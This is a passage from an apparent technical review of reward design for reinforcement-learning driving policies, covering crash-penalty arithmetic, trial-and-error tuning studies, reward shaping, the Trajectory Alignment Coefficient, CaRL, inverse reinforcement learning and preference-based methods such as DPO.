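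Under the CARLA reward, each completed 1 km trip earns 1,003 points. A car at the lower bound completes about 2,000 trips for every crash. For driving and parking to score equally, the penalty for a crash has to cancel the points from all of those trips, so it must be about 2 million. At the upper bound, it must be about 75 million. The designer would have to raise the weight on damage from 0.00002 to somewhere between those two numbers.

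Because this reward gives 1 point per metre, the penalty is roughly the number of metres the car must drive per collision for driving to be worthwhile. The size of the penalty is less strange given that good drivers crash so rarely that a single crash has to outweigh a very large amount of ordinary progress. However, a penalty that large causes trouble early in training, when a policy crashes constantly and may learn never to start driving.

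### The same check on PDMS

The audit is older than PDMS, but the same calculation works for PDMS. A perfect plan scores 1, standing still scores 7/12, and hitting another road user scores 0.

p = (7/12 − 0) / (1 − 0) ≈ 0.58

A policy that planned perfectly in 59 per cent of scenes and crashed in the other 41 per cent would therefore score slightly higher than one that never moved. If each scene covered 40 metres, the first policy would crash about once every 76 metres.

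This calculation applies only to scenes where the car could have moved. In a queue at a red light, the reference planner may make no progress either, so dividing by its progress makes no sense. The benchmark needs a separate rule for these scenes that doesn't take points off for standing still, which is the right plan there. PDMS also covers only a few seconds at a time, so a crash rate per scene can't be read as a crash rate per trip.

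Current planners are also far from this indifference point. One trained by Chen and colleagues, for example, averaged 98.4 out of 100 on the collision factor. A more useful question for planners this good is how much extra progress makes up for one more crash.

If every plan in a set of 100 scenes makes 80 per cent of the achievable progress and has no faults, each scores 0.92. If one plan leads to a crash instead, the total falls by 0.92. An increase in progress from 80 to 82.2 per cent in the other 99 scenes makes up for this. In a scene where the car could have covered 40 metres, that increase is about 90 centimetres. A policy that crashes in one more scene per hundred but gets 90 centimetres further in all the others would have the same average PDMS.

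Engineers can notice such a trade because published results usually list the collision factor separately, but a policy trained on PDMS alone receives only the combined score. Unlike most of the audited rewards, PDMS ranks a crash below standing still, though it still penalizes crashes very lightly.

### Tuning the reward until the car drives well

All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error. This method exposes blatant failures, and Knox and colleagues think this may be why they saw no catastrophic ones in the driving literature.

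They object that the designer ends up changing the task definition to suit one learner. The weights may work well only with the algorithm and training length used during tuning. The designer may then train the final policy for longer, or another team may use the same reward to compare several algorithms. In that comparison, the algorithm used for tuning has an unfair advantage.

Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of tuning. A designer can adjust a shaping reward that is separate from the definition of success, or change the main reward after learning something new about what people want. In an example of the second, a designer watches a trained car pass very close to parked vehicles, realises that somebody could open a door, and adds a term for clearance. Doubling the weight on progress because training has stalled is different, since nobody's view of good driving has changed.

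Booth, Knox and colleagues tested the effects of this kind of tuning in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They first surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward in the past year. Twenty-two had refined it by trial and error, and 18 had evaluated it by watching the agent after training. Only two had scored example trajectories, the method that exposed the faults in the driving rewards.

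The experiments used a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. It must eat at every step to avoid hunger, but it can't eat when thirsty, and it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The number of steps without hunger is the true measure of success, so the researchers could use it to check how good each reward was.

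They trained ten agents on each of 5,196 rewards, ranked the rewards by the agents' success, and repeated this with a different discount factor or learning rate. They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written. A rank correlation of 1 means the rewards come out in the same order under two settings, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Change in the learner | Rewards | Rank correlation |
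|---|---|---|
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor from 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Knowing which rewards worked best with one learner was almost no help in predicting which would work best with another. One reward gave the agent 0.1 points when it was neither hungry nor thirsty and subtracted 1 point otherwise. Over 1,000 training runs with a discount factor of 0.8, agents averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger per run. With a discount factor of 0.99, they averaged about 13,000.

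Chance probably explains part of the low correlations, because averages over only ten agents per reward are noisy, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. Chance also exaggerates the most striking cases. With one reward, agents averaged 232,055 steps without hunger when trained with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. This gap is still very large, but smaller, as expected when an extreme result is retested.

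### Why experts write rewards that fail

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, to solve the same task. Each had about an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and could train and watch agents as often as time allowed. The ten best entries won a $10 bonus.

Of the 30 people, 25 submitted rewards that made the right behaviour optimal when food and water were in adjacent corners. Only 14 submitted rewards that did so when food and water were in opposite corners, so the other 16 had written rewards that failed to define the task.

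The study also found overfitting. Among the 22 people who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded an earlier reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. A final reward could fail this test fairly easily, because the researchers replaced each participant's own algorithm and settings with standard ones, and losing with any one of the three was enough. Many of the final rewards therefore didn't transfer well, but the participants may still have chosen well for the algorithm they were using.

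The failures to define the task are more worrying, and most had the same cause. Twenty-five people chose the rewards by asking how good each state was. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking, even though they look sensible as a ranking of states.

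Some rough arithmetic shows why. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, food and water are nine steps apart. If the agent is lucky and doesn't get thirsty on the way to the food, it earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points on the walk and about 10 points from eating before it becomes thirsty. It then loses 9 points walking back to the water. The trip earns about 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, whereas drinking earns up to 0.3 per step without moving.

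The participants had ranked individual states when they should have ranked whole trajectories. Only about 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time. The CIRL reward has a similar problem, because a collision loses the car only 100 points, while earning 60 points ten times a second gives it 18,000 in half a minute.

Booth and colleagues studied only one small task, so their figures may not apply to driving. But the participants had advantages that driving engineers lack. They could see a graph of true success while the agent trained, and they had only four numbers to choose. A driving engineer who overfits a reward may have no independent measure to detect it with.

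### A score for agreement with people

The checks on driving rewards give a yes-or-no answer for each pair of drives. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories, and a program ranks the same set by return. The coefficient then measures how well the two rankings agree:

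(A − D) / √((A + D + Tᵣ) × (A + D + Tₕ))

A is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Tᵣ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and Tₕ is the number that tie only in the person's ranking. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Without ties, the score is (A − D) divided by the number of pairs.

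The items being ranked can also be gambles. In a driving example, arriving scores 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. The fourth item is a policy that arrives nine times in ten and otherwise crashes, so its expected return is 4. The reward therefore ranks this policy above staying parked, while most people would choose to stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The same fault shows in the indifference point, where the gamble and staying parked have equal expected return. There the probability of arriving, p, is 50/60 = 0.83, and the policy's 0.9 is above it.

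The CARLA reward does worse on these four options. It also ranks the crash above the parked car, so it agrees with people on four pairs and disagrees on two, which gives a coefficient of 0.33. A weakness of the coefficient is that it counts every pair equally. Preferring a certain crash to staying parked lowers it as much as preferring a slightly slower route. Adding easy pairs, such as arriving safely against crashing, would raise it without improving the reward. A designer should look at where the reward and people disagree as well as at the coefficient.

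The coefficient is practical because it can be computed without a correct reward for comparison and without training a policy on the reward under test. It also doesn't change when the designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number. In the food-and-water task, the person doesn't have to rank very many trajectories, because scores from 12 closely matched those from 1,200. But only four kinds of state affect the reward in that task, and 12 drives could hardly include every situation that matters on a road.

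Eleven practitioners tested the coefficient on the food-and-water task. In each round they saw two rewards and an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories, and had to choose the reward that fitted the expert's preferences better. With no other help, they chose the reward that trained better agents 65 per cent of the time. With the coefficient they did so 93 per cent of the time, and with an added chart of the rankings, 95 per cent. On a seven-point scale, they rated the mental workload 3.19 on average without help, 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with the chart as well. They also finished faster on average with help, but the difference was not statistically significant.

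The study tested the coefficient under favourable conditions. The researchers generated the ranking from the task's true measure of success instead of asking an expert, so the coefficient showed participants how well each reward matched the measure later used to judge their choices. In driving, someone would have to produce the ranking, which takes time, and a passenger and a cyclist might produce different ones. Participants also chose between two finished rewards, which is much easier than writing one.

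The follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), studied this harder task. Practitioners who tuned rewards by hand with the coefficient produced rewards that trained more successful policies, and they reported 30 per cent less mental workload than without it. They still worked by trial and error, going through 40 iterations of their designs.

Checking rewards this way can save more effort when a computer writes the candidates. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, had a language model write rewards for a racing game from a text description of the desired driving. Training a full racing agent takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, so they used a version of the coefficient to discard the least promising rewards before training. The rankings came from another model that had compared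 earlier agents using video and driving data. A high score therefore meant agreement with that model's judgement, which may differ from a person's.

Ma and colleagues also compared average reward per step instead of total return, because the trajectories varied in length and racing resembles a task that never ends. For a drive that ends, averaging could hide a serious fault in the reward. With a time penalty of 30 points a minute, the earlier reward gives −50 for a successful two-minute drive and −45 for a drive that crashes after one minute. The successful drive averages −25 per minute and the crash −45, which is the right order, but a policy trained to maximise total reward would still do better by crashing.

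## Rewards that guide learning and rewards that define success

A collision penalty that matches human crash rates is far larger than anything else in a driving reward, for example 2 million points when a whole trip earns about 1,000. Such a penalty describes the true objective better, but it is hard to learn from. Crashes are so rare and penalized so heavily that the average return is difficult to estimate, and a policy that drives badly gets its highest return by never moving. Designers usually try to make learning easier with shaping rewards, which give points for behavior that tends to accompany good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. Shaping rewards can also change which policy is best, and most published driving rewards do nothing to prevent that.

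### A rare and very expensive crash

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, consider a car learning to overtake. An attempt without a crash earns a reward between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car gets past and how smoothly. A crash, which happens with probability p, earns −r.

Crashes lower the expected return by p × r. If this product is much smaller than 1, a reckless policy can gain more from extra successful overtakes than it loses from extra crashes. The designer therefore has to set r to at least about 1/p to keep the crash risk down to p, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it should be much larger. They then show that the variance of the return, which measures how widely it scatters around its average, is about p × r², or about 1/p when r = 1/p.

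Suppose the acceptable risk is one crash in a million attempts. The penalty is then 1 million points, and the variance is 0.000001 × 1,000,000² = 1 million. The standard deviation is therefore 1,000 points, although the best and worst attempts without a crash differ by only 2 points. Estimating the policy's average return with a typical error of 0.1 points would take about 100 million attempts, whereas 100 would be enough if crashes were impossible.

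If the training program collects attempts in batches of 10,000, about 99 in 100 batches contain no crash, and in those a slightly reckless policy looks better than a careful one. In the remaining batch, a single crash lowers the average by 100 points. A simple learning algorithm would then make every action in the attempt with the crash much less likely, including the harmless ones.

The usual way to reduce variance is to subtract a baseline, such as a critic's estimate of the expected return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this isn't enough here, because the program has to estimate the baseline from the same rare crashes. They add that if a crash has probability p, a learner needs 1/p attempts on average to experience one. At their example of an acceptable risk, one in a billion, that means a billion attempts.

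The argument applies mainly to later training. A beginner crashes often and has many crashes to learn from, but they become scarce as it improves. The argument also assumes that the learner practises on ordinary drives. A simulator can instead start many episodes in dangerous situations, and a designer can penalise near misses, which are much more common than crashes.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prefer to leave crashes out of the reward. The learned part of their system chooses a target speed, a position across the lanes and which cars to give way to. A separate, unlearned planner then finds the path that best fits these choices. It rejects any path that leaves the road or comes too close to where it predicts another car will be, so it may not prevent a crash if those predictions are wrong. The team tried the system on a merge where cars from both sides have to cross over, and called the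 result a demonstration because it relied on proprietary software and data.

### Why a beginner may stay parked

Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that crash penalties large enough to demand human-level safety may keep a policy from learning to drive. Suppose the CARLA reward has a crash penalty of 2 million, and an untrained policy crashes on half of its 1 km trips. It loses about 1 million points per trip on average, while a parked car scores zero. The algorithm may correctly learn that a driver this bad should stay parked, but then the policy gets no driving practice from which to improve.

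Knox and colleagues argue against making a training reward lenient toward crashes, because the right amount of leniency depends on how well the current policy drives. They say the leniency would have to keep changing as the learner improves, but the definition of the task should stay the same. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives well enough, or using shaping that the designer keeps separate from the true reward.

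Starting with imitation learning, as most teams now do, only partly solves the problem. A policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred is much better than a beginner, but with a crash penalty of 2 million points it still loses an average of about 19,000 points per trip, so staying parked scores better.

### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward, F, that a designer can add at each step without changing which policies are best:

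F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The designer chooses the potential Φ, a function that assigns each state a number for how promising it is. In driving, the potential could be the distance already covered along the route. The agent gains points when it moves to a more promising state and loses them when it moves back. As before, γ is the discount factor.

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, use a row of four squares with a goal beyond the right-hand end. Each move along the row loses the agent 1 point, the final move into the goal earns 100, and rewards are not discounted (γ = 1). To help the agent learn faster, a designer could add 3 points for each move to the right along the row. Or the designer could give the squares potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, which would add 3 points for each move to the right along the row and subtract 3 for each move to the left.

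| | No shaping | Bonus for moving right | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move right | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| One move left | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| One move left and back again | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Straight to the goal from the left-hand end | 97 | 106 | 106 |

With the one-way bonus, the agent earns a point each time it moves left and back again, so it can collect more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. With the potential, the 3 points it gains by moving right cancel the 3 it lost by moving left, so it loses 2 points per loop, as it does without shaping.

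Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) ran into this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, when they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it was rewarded on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and wasn't penalised on the rest.

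The proof for potentials uses the same cancellation. Every state between the start and the end contributes its potential twice, once with a plus sign when the agent arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. Over a trajectory of N steps from s₀ to s_N, only the two ends remain:

total shaping = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential is the same for every policy. If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the discounted potential of the latest state shrinks to zero over time. Shaping then adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it can't change their ranking.

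With discounting, the shaping reward for a single step can look wrong even though the total is right. Suppose a car is 100 metres from its destination, Φ is minus the remaining distance, and γ is 0.99. If the car stays where it is, each step earns 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 point. If it never moves, the discounted sum of those points is 100. But a car that drives to the destination also collects a discounted total of 100 from shaping, so the parked car has no advantage. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states that steps around a loop may earn shaping reward, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

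Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer makes no assumptions about how the environment responds to actions or what the task rewards, potential-based rewards are essentially the only additional rewards certain to be safe. Others can be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to show why.

The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. The ideal potential is the highest expected return achievable from each state, because the agent would then only have to look one step ahead. A designer who knew those values would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate, such as one based on the remaining distance.

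Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that adding a potential-based shaping reward produces the same updates as using the potential as the learner's initial estimate of how good each state is. The reward therefore acts as a first guess that experience can correct. Bahrpeyma cautions that the proof covers simple learners that keep a separate value for every state and action, whereas driving policies use neural networks. The review cites neural-network experiments in which Müller and Kudenko improved learning by adding the same constant to every potential, which in theory should make no difference.

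### What happens when the drive ends

A drive does end, and different policies end it in different places, so the last potential in the formula no longer disappears. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two endings, one worth 0 points and the other 100. If the designer gives them potentials of 1,000 and 10, then without discounting the worse ending scores 1,000 and the better one 110.

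Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in the state where the trajectory ends, including when time runs out. The table shows this for the 1 km drive from the opening example, with a potential of 1 point per 100 metres covered and no discounting.

| Drive | Shaping points on the way | Adjustment at the end | Total from shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Crash halfway | 5 | −5 | 0 |
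| Never leaving | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the adjustment, the totals are 10, 5 and 0, the same as the progress points in the opening example. When the collision penalty was only 2, those points made a certain crash score higher than staying parked. An ordinary progress term is therefore a potential without the adjustment at the end, which is why it can change which drive is best.

Although the car loses points when it arrives, the designer can add a separate reward for arriving, say 10 points, and set the penalty for a crash independently. The progress points then only help the car learn, and the designer can change or remove them without changing the task.

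### The hints in published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications in their audit used shaping, and thought that two more arguably did. The shaping rewarded behavior such as staying near the middle of the lane, overtaking, keeping away from other vehicles and steering straight. The researchers looked closely at eight of the 13. None of these eight papers separated the shaping rewards from the reward for success or discussed whether shaping might change the best policy, and only two acknowledged using it.

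Most of the eight papers also judged their policies by measures other than return, and only three reported the return. Without it, the cause of bad driving is hard to find. If a trained car often crashes but earns a high return, the reward is probably at fault, but if its return is low, the algorithm may have failed to learn the rewarded behavior.

One published reward penalised lane changes. This is usually sensible, since needless lane changes annoy passengers and surprise other drivers. But suppose a pedestrian is walking unsteadily along the edge of a road with two lanes in each direction. Staying in the outer lane carries a 2 per cent risk of hitting the pedestrian, and moving over removes that risk. If the penalty is 20 points for a collision and 0.5 for a lane change, the expected penalty is 0.4 points for staying and at least 0.5 for moving over, so the best policy under this reward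 is to stay close to the pedestrian.

A larger collision penalty would help. With a penalty of 2 million, a single lane change would be worthwhile even to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of collision. Hints are therefore more dangerous in a reward that penalises crashes too lightly, and all the rewards that Knox and colleagues tested for risk did so.

The designer could also turn the penalty into a potential, so that the car loses 0.5 points when it leaves the outer lane and regains them when it returns. Passing the pedestrian would then carry no net penalty. The CARLA reward already treats the pavement this way, because a car regains its lost points when it returns to the road. This would work well in a hint, but the reward has no other term for driving on the pavement, so a car can drive along it for 200 metres without a lasting penalty.

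Knox and colleagues argue that people want to save fuel, so giving up a little of something else for it can be an improvement overall. This is their answer to the objection that any reward term can lead to a bad tradeoff, as when a fuel penalty discourages a car from accelerating out of danger. With the right weight, the penalty would have almost no effect on crashes. But nobody wants a car to stay in its lane for its own sake, and a policy that earns more reward for doing so may be driving worse.

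In driving, it isn't always clear whether a reward term is a hint or part of the goal. Passengers may dislike being moved from side to side, in which case some penalty for lane changes belongs in the true reward. Penalizing the sideways acceleration they feel would be more accurate, because the car could then change lanes gently with little penalty.

### Raising the crash penalty during training

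Knox and colleagues suggest setting the crash penalty low at first, to get an untrained agent moving, and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. The designer decides the true value beforehand and treats the temporary reduction as shaping. Once the penalty reaches that value, the agent is training on the true reward.

The table shows how large the penalty could be at each stage before staying parked scored higher than driving. It uses the CARLA reward, 1 km trips and crashes that happen halfway.

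| Trips that end in a crash | Highest penalty at which driving is still worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | about 1,500 |
| 1 in 10 | about 9,500 |
| 1 in 100 | about 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 million |
| 1 in 2,000 | about 2 million |

The designer has to raise the penalty gradually, as the policy improves. If the penalty jumps to 100,000 while the car still crashes on one trip in ten, parking becomes the better choice again. But keeping it at 1,500 for too long reinforces reckless driving, which may then be hard to unlearn. Returning to the true reward makes the right policy optimal again, but the algorithm may still not find it.

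The rising penalty also postpones the variance problem. When the car crashes on one trip in ten and the penalty is 9,500, the standard deviation of the return is about 3,000 points. At one crash in 2,000 trips and a penalty of 2 million, it is about 45,000, while a successful trip still earns 1,003. The method therefore helps a beginner start driving much more than it helps a fairly good driver become very safe.

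The same approach works for other hints. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes *Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping*, a method by Behboudian and colleagues that shrinks the shaping rewards during training so that they can't affect the best policy by the end. A potential doesn't have to shrink this way. Bahrpeyma explains that a designer can even revise it during training, as long as each step subtracts the old state's potential at the time the agent left it and adds the new state's potential at the time the agent reached it.

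### Driving without most of the hints

A designer could also leave out most of the hints. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) argue in *CaRL* that hints can hold a policy back once there is enough computing power to train without them. They compared their reward with the one from Roach, a popular planner for CARLA. Roach's reward adds up points for being close to a target speed, position and direction, which hand-written rules calculate. If those targets are bad, the car still earns points for following them.

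One of the rewards Roach used to guide learning had an unintended effect. The car earned reward for standing still at a red light, where the correct speed was zero. Lights in CARLA stay red much longer than green, so some policies learned to wait through the green light and collect more reward at the next red one. Many stopped doing this with further training, but they still approached green lights unusually slowly.

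The reward in CaRL has one source of points, which is progress along the route:

reward = progress × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

Progress is the percentage of the route that the car covers in that step, so a full route is worth 100 points. Each factor p is 1 if the car obeys a particular rule and lower if it doesn't. These factors cover faults such as speeding, which the car may have to commit to avoid something worse. A serious fault such as a collision ends the episode, so the car can't earn the rest of its progress points. T is a further penalty of 1 point for a collision or running a red light. The car earns nothing by waiting at a light, and the reward doesn't specify where in the lane it should be.

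Jaeger and colleagues trained policies on both rewards with PPO and tested them on 36 routes of 1 to 2 km. They varied the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps the algorithm averages over for each policy update. The driving score, from 0 to 100, is route completion multiplied by a factor that falls with every infraction. Each figure is the mean of five training runs, followed by the standard deviation between runs.

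| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach, with detailed hints | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL, mainly route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The hints helped considerably with the small mini-batch. With the large one, Roach's policies got stuck standing still on many routes, because a stationary car still earned points for its position and direction. By the end of training, they had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that the random variation from small mini-batches can help a policy escape this kind of trap, and that larger mini-batches average out that variation.

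With each reward at its better mini-batch size, the scores are 38 and 34, a small difference given how much the runs varied. Changing PPO's settings had a larger effect, raising Roach's score from 22 to 33 with the same reward. The evidence that the simpler reward produces better driving from the same amount of data is therefore weak.

Its main advantage is that it allows much more training. Large mini-batches let many simulators run in parallel. Jaeger and colleagues used this to increase training from 10 million to 300 million samples, with a mini-batch of 16,384, and the driving score rose from 31 to 64. The training took a week on one machine with eight GPUs.

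They report a lead of 42 points over Roach, but Roach's score of 22 comes from its original settings and 10 million samples. The gap therefore reflects different settings and 30 times as much data, as well as the reward. On nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, a version trained on 500 million samples scored 91.3 when the other cars followed their recorded paths and 90.6 when they reacted, the best results for a learned planner in the comparison.

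All of these policies received exact information about their surroundings, so the results don't show how well the reward would work with cameras. A planner made of hand-written rules scored 73 on the CARLA routes, 9 points more than CaRL, but it had an unfair advantage because it received information about upcoming hazards from the simulator.

CaRL also doesn't penalize crashes correctly. A car that completes the route earns 100 points, one that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49, and a parked car earns nothing. Like most of the rewards in the audit, it therefore ranks a certain crash above staying parked. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty T small so that a beginner wouldn't lose points by starting to drive. They point out that the best result under their reward is also the best under the benchmark, because both require the car to finish the route without an infraction. That is true when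 a perfect drive is possible, but the reward gives poor guidance when the car has to decide whether the fog is too thick to set off.

CaRL also guides learning, because the car receives points for progress at every step. This helps much more than the single point that Agarwal and colleagues gave their car for arriving. CaRL's experiment shows that a policy can learn from this steady signal without rewards that specify its ideal speed and position.

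Systems from 2026 give some support to both approaches. The reward in *CLEAR* has the same form as CaRL's, and it worked for a policy that started from a vision-language model. Rowe and colleagues used a reward that sums many terms, and their policy still learned from 25 billion training steps, so extra terms don't always prevent a policy from benefiting from more training.

The size of the hints may explain the difference. In Rowe and colleagues' reward, a car earns 1 point for reaching its goal but at most 0.1 points in a 20-second episode for moving along the lane. The car must be moving to earn the smaller reward, whereas Roach's policies could collect points for position and direction while stationary.

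## Learning the reward from people and from models

People can recognise good driving without writing a formula for it, and several methods use this ability in place of hand-written terms and weights. A program can infer a reward from recordings of good driving or from people's choices between two drives. More recently, researchers have used large pretrained models to judge driving or to write the reward code.

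### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward under which observed behaviour is close to optimal, rather than starting with a reward and searching for the best policy, as ordinary reinforcement learning does.

Abbeel and Ng applied the idea to driving in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). In their simulator, a car moves through slower traffic on a three-lane motorway and can leave the road on either side. They demonstrated several driving styles for about two minutes each, including one that avoided other cars and one that hit as many as possible. They described each moment by a few features, such as the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane, and assumed the driver's unknown reward was a weighted sum of these features.

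The program looks for the weights in rounds. It first averages each feature over the demonstration. Suppose the demonstrator spent 80 per cent of the time in the right-hand lane and 2 per cent within a car's length of another vehicle, while the program's first policy spent 50 per cent in the right-hand lane and 10 per cent too close. The program picks the weights that make the demonstrator's reward exceed this policy's by the most, which here means a positive weight on the right-hand lane and a negative one on driving too close. It trains a second policy on that reward, then looks for weights that give the demonstrator a higher reward than both policies. It stops when it can closely match the demonstrator's averages.

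Once the averages match, the policy and the driver earn the same return under any weights on those features, including the driver's true weights, so the program can copy a driver without working out the driver's reward. It copies a bad driver just as well, and in the simulator it learned a driving style that involved hitting other cars. It also can't learn to slow down near schools if no feature records where schools are.

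Copying the driver is easier than identifying the reward because, as Ng and Russell pointed out in 2000, many rewards fit the same behaviour. If the reward is zero at every step, all policies are equally good, so any demonstration is optimal. A constant reward of 5 has the same effect when all drives last equally long. Less trivial examples come from adding a potential-based shaping reward to the driver's true reward, which leaves the best policies unchanged.

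It is also hard to infer the size of the crash penalty from demonstrations. Suppose a careful driver makes a thousand 1 km trips in good weather without crashing. Under the CARLA reward, which gives one point per metre, crash penalties of 500 and 2 million both fit this behaviour, because with either one the best choice is to set off and not crash. A foggy morning when the driver stayed at home would be more informative. If the driver thought that one trip in 100 in such fog would end in a crash, staying at home would imply a penalty of more than about 100,000, but recordings of driving don't include the trips that people decided not to make.

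The program needs an extra rule to choose among the rewards that fit, such as preferring the weights with the widest margin. The rule selects a single reward, but it may not be the driver's. This hardly matters if the car only has to copy the driver on the same roads, but it matters more if engineers use the reward to train a policy for another city, where rewards that fitted equally well may favour different behaviour.

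Learning a reward from an expert also has practical problems. Ye and colleagues say it becomes overly complex when the agent has many possible states and actions. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect*, add that it needs large, high-quality datasets and that the learned rewards often work poorly in new situations.

### Asking people which drive is better

People can also compare two drives, which is often easier than demonstrating a good one or giving it a score. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, connects such choices to returns:

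P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G(A) − G(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in returns. Suppose a car can pass a parked van in two ways. Drive A leaves more room and has a return of 3, and drive B has a return of 2. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that 73 per cent of people will choose A. It would predict 50 per cent if the returns were equal, and 95 per cent if A's return were higher by 3.

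Training estimates the returns from the recorded choices. A neural network computes a reward for each step, and the program adds these up to get a return for each of the two drives. It then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more probable. If 80 of 100 people choose drive A, the best fit makes A's return higher than the other drive's by ln(80/20), or about 1.39. Only the difference between the returns affects the prediction, so adding 10 points to both leaves the prediction unchanged.

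The size of the crash penalty is a problem here as well. If all 100 people prefer a parked car to a crash, a reward difference of 5 between the two gives each person's choice a probability of 99.3 per cent, and a difference of 10 gives it 99.995 per cent. A larger difference always fits slightly better, so the length of training and other technical settings determine the penalty. To learn how bad people think a crash is, the designer has to ask about gambles, such as a choice between a cancelled trip and a trip with a one-in-100,000 chance of a crash, but few people have a reliable sense of such small risks.

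The formula also treats disagreement as random variation around one shared ranking. In the example of the robotaxi waiting to turn across traffic, suppose that 90 per cent of passengers want it to take the next gap but only 10 per cent of cyclists do. If the designer asks equal numbers of each, the choices split evenly and both options get the same return. If the designer asks nine passengers for every cyclist, 82 per cent of the answers favour going, and the return for going is about 1.5 points higher than for waiting. The learned reward therefore depends on the mix of people asked, even when nobody's preferences change.

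### Skipping the separate reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons directly. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces the return of a path A with

β × log(π(A) / π₀(A))

Here π(A) is the probability that the policy gives to path A, and π₀(A) is the probability given by a copy of the policy frozen before this training. The constant β controls how far the comparisons move the policy from that copy.

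Suppose the copy gives path A a probability of 10 per cent and path B 20 per cent, and a rater prefers A. At first the policy is identical to the copy, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives a 50 per cent chance that the rater prefers A. Training makes the preferred path more likely relative to the rejected one. If it swaps the policy's two probabilities, the logarithms become 0.69 and −0.69, and with β = 1 the formula gives an 80 per cent chance that the rater prefers A.

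Yang and colleagues call how the pairs are constructed the central design choice in this family of methods. The preferences don't have to come from a person. In *DriveDPO*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built their pairs automatically from PDMS and the distance to a human driver's path. The preferred path had the best combination of the two, while the rejected path had a low PDMS but was close to either the human's path or the preferred one.

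They chose such pairs because ordinary imitation can penalise two errors equally even when one is more dangerous. In an emergency stop, for example, a plan that ends two metres beyond the human driver's stopping point may hit the car in front, while one that ends two metres short is usually safe. A pair can teach the policy this difference. But no person compared the paths, so the reward behind these preferences is still designer-specified.

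### The Rater Feedback Score

Waymo's open dataset for end-to-end driving contains human judgements. For each scene, expert raters provide three possible paths, each with a score from 0 to 10. The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) of a new plan depends on the closest of these paths. If the plan stays within a set area around that path, called the trust region, it receives that path's score.

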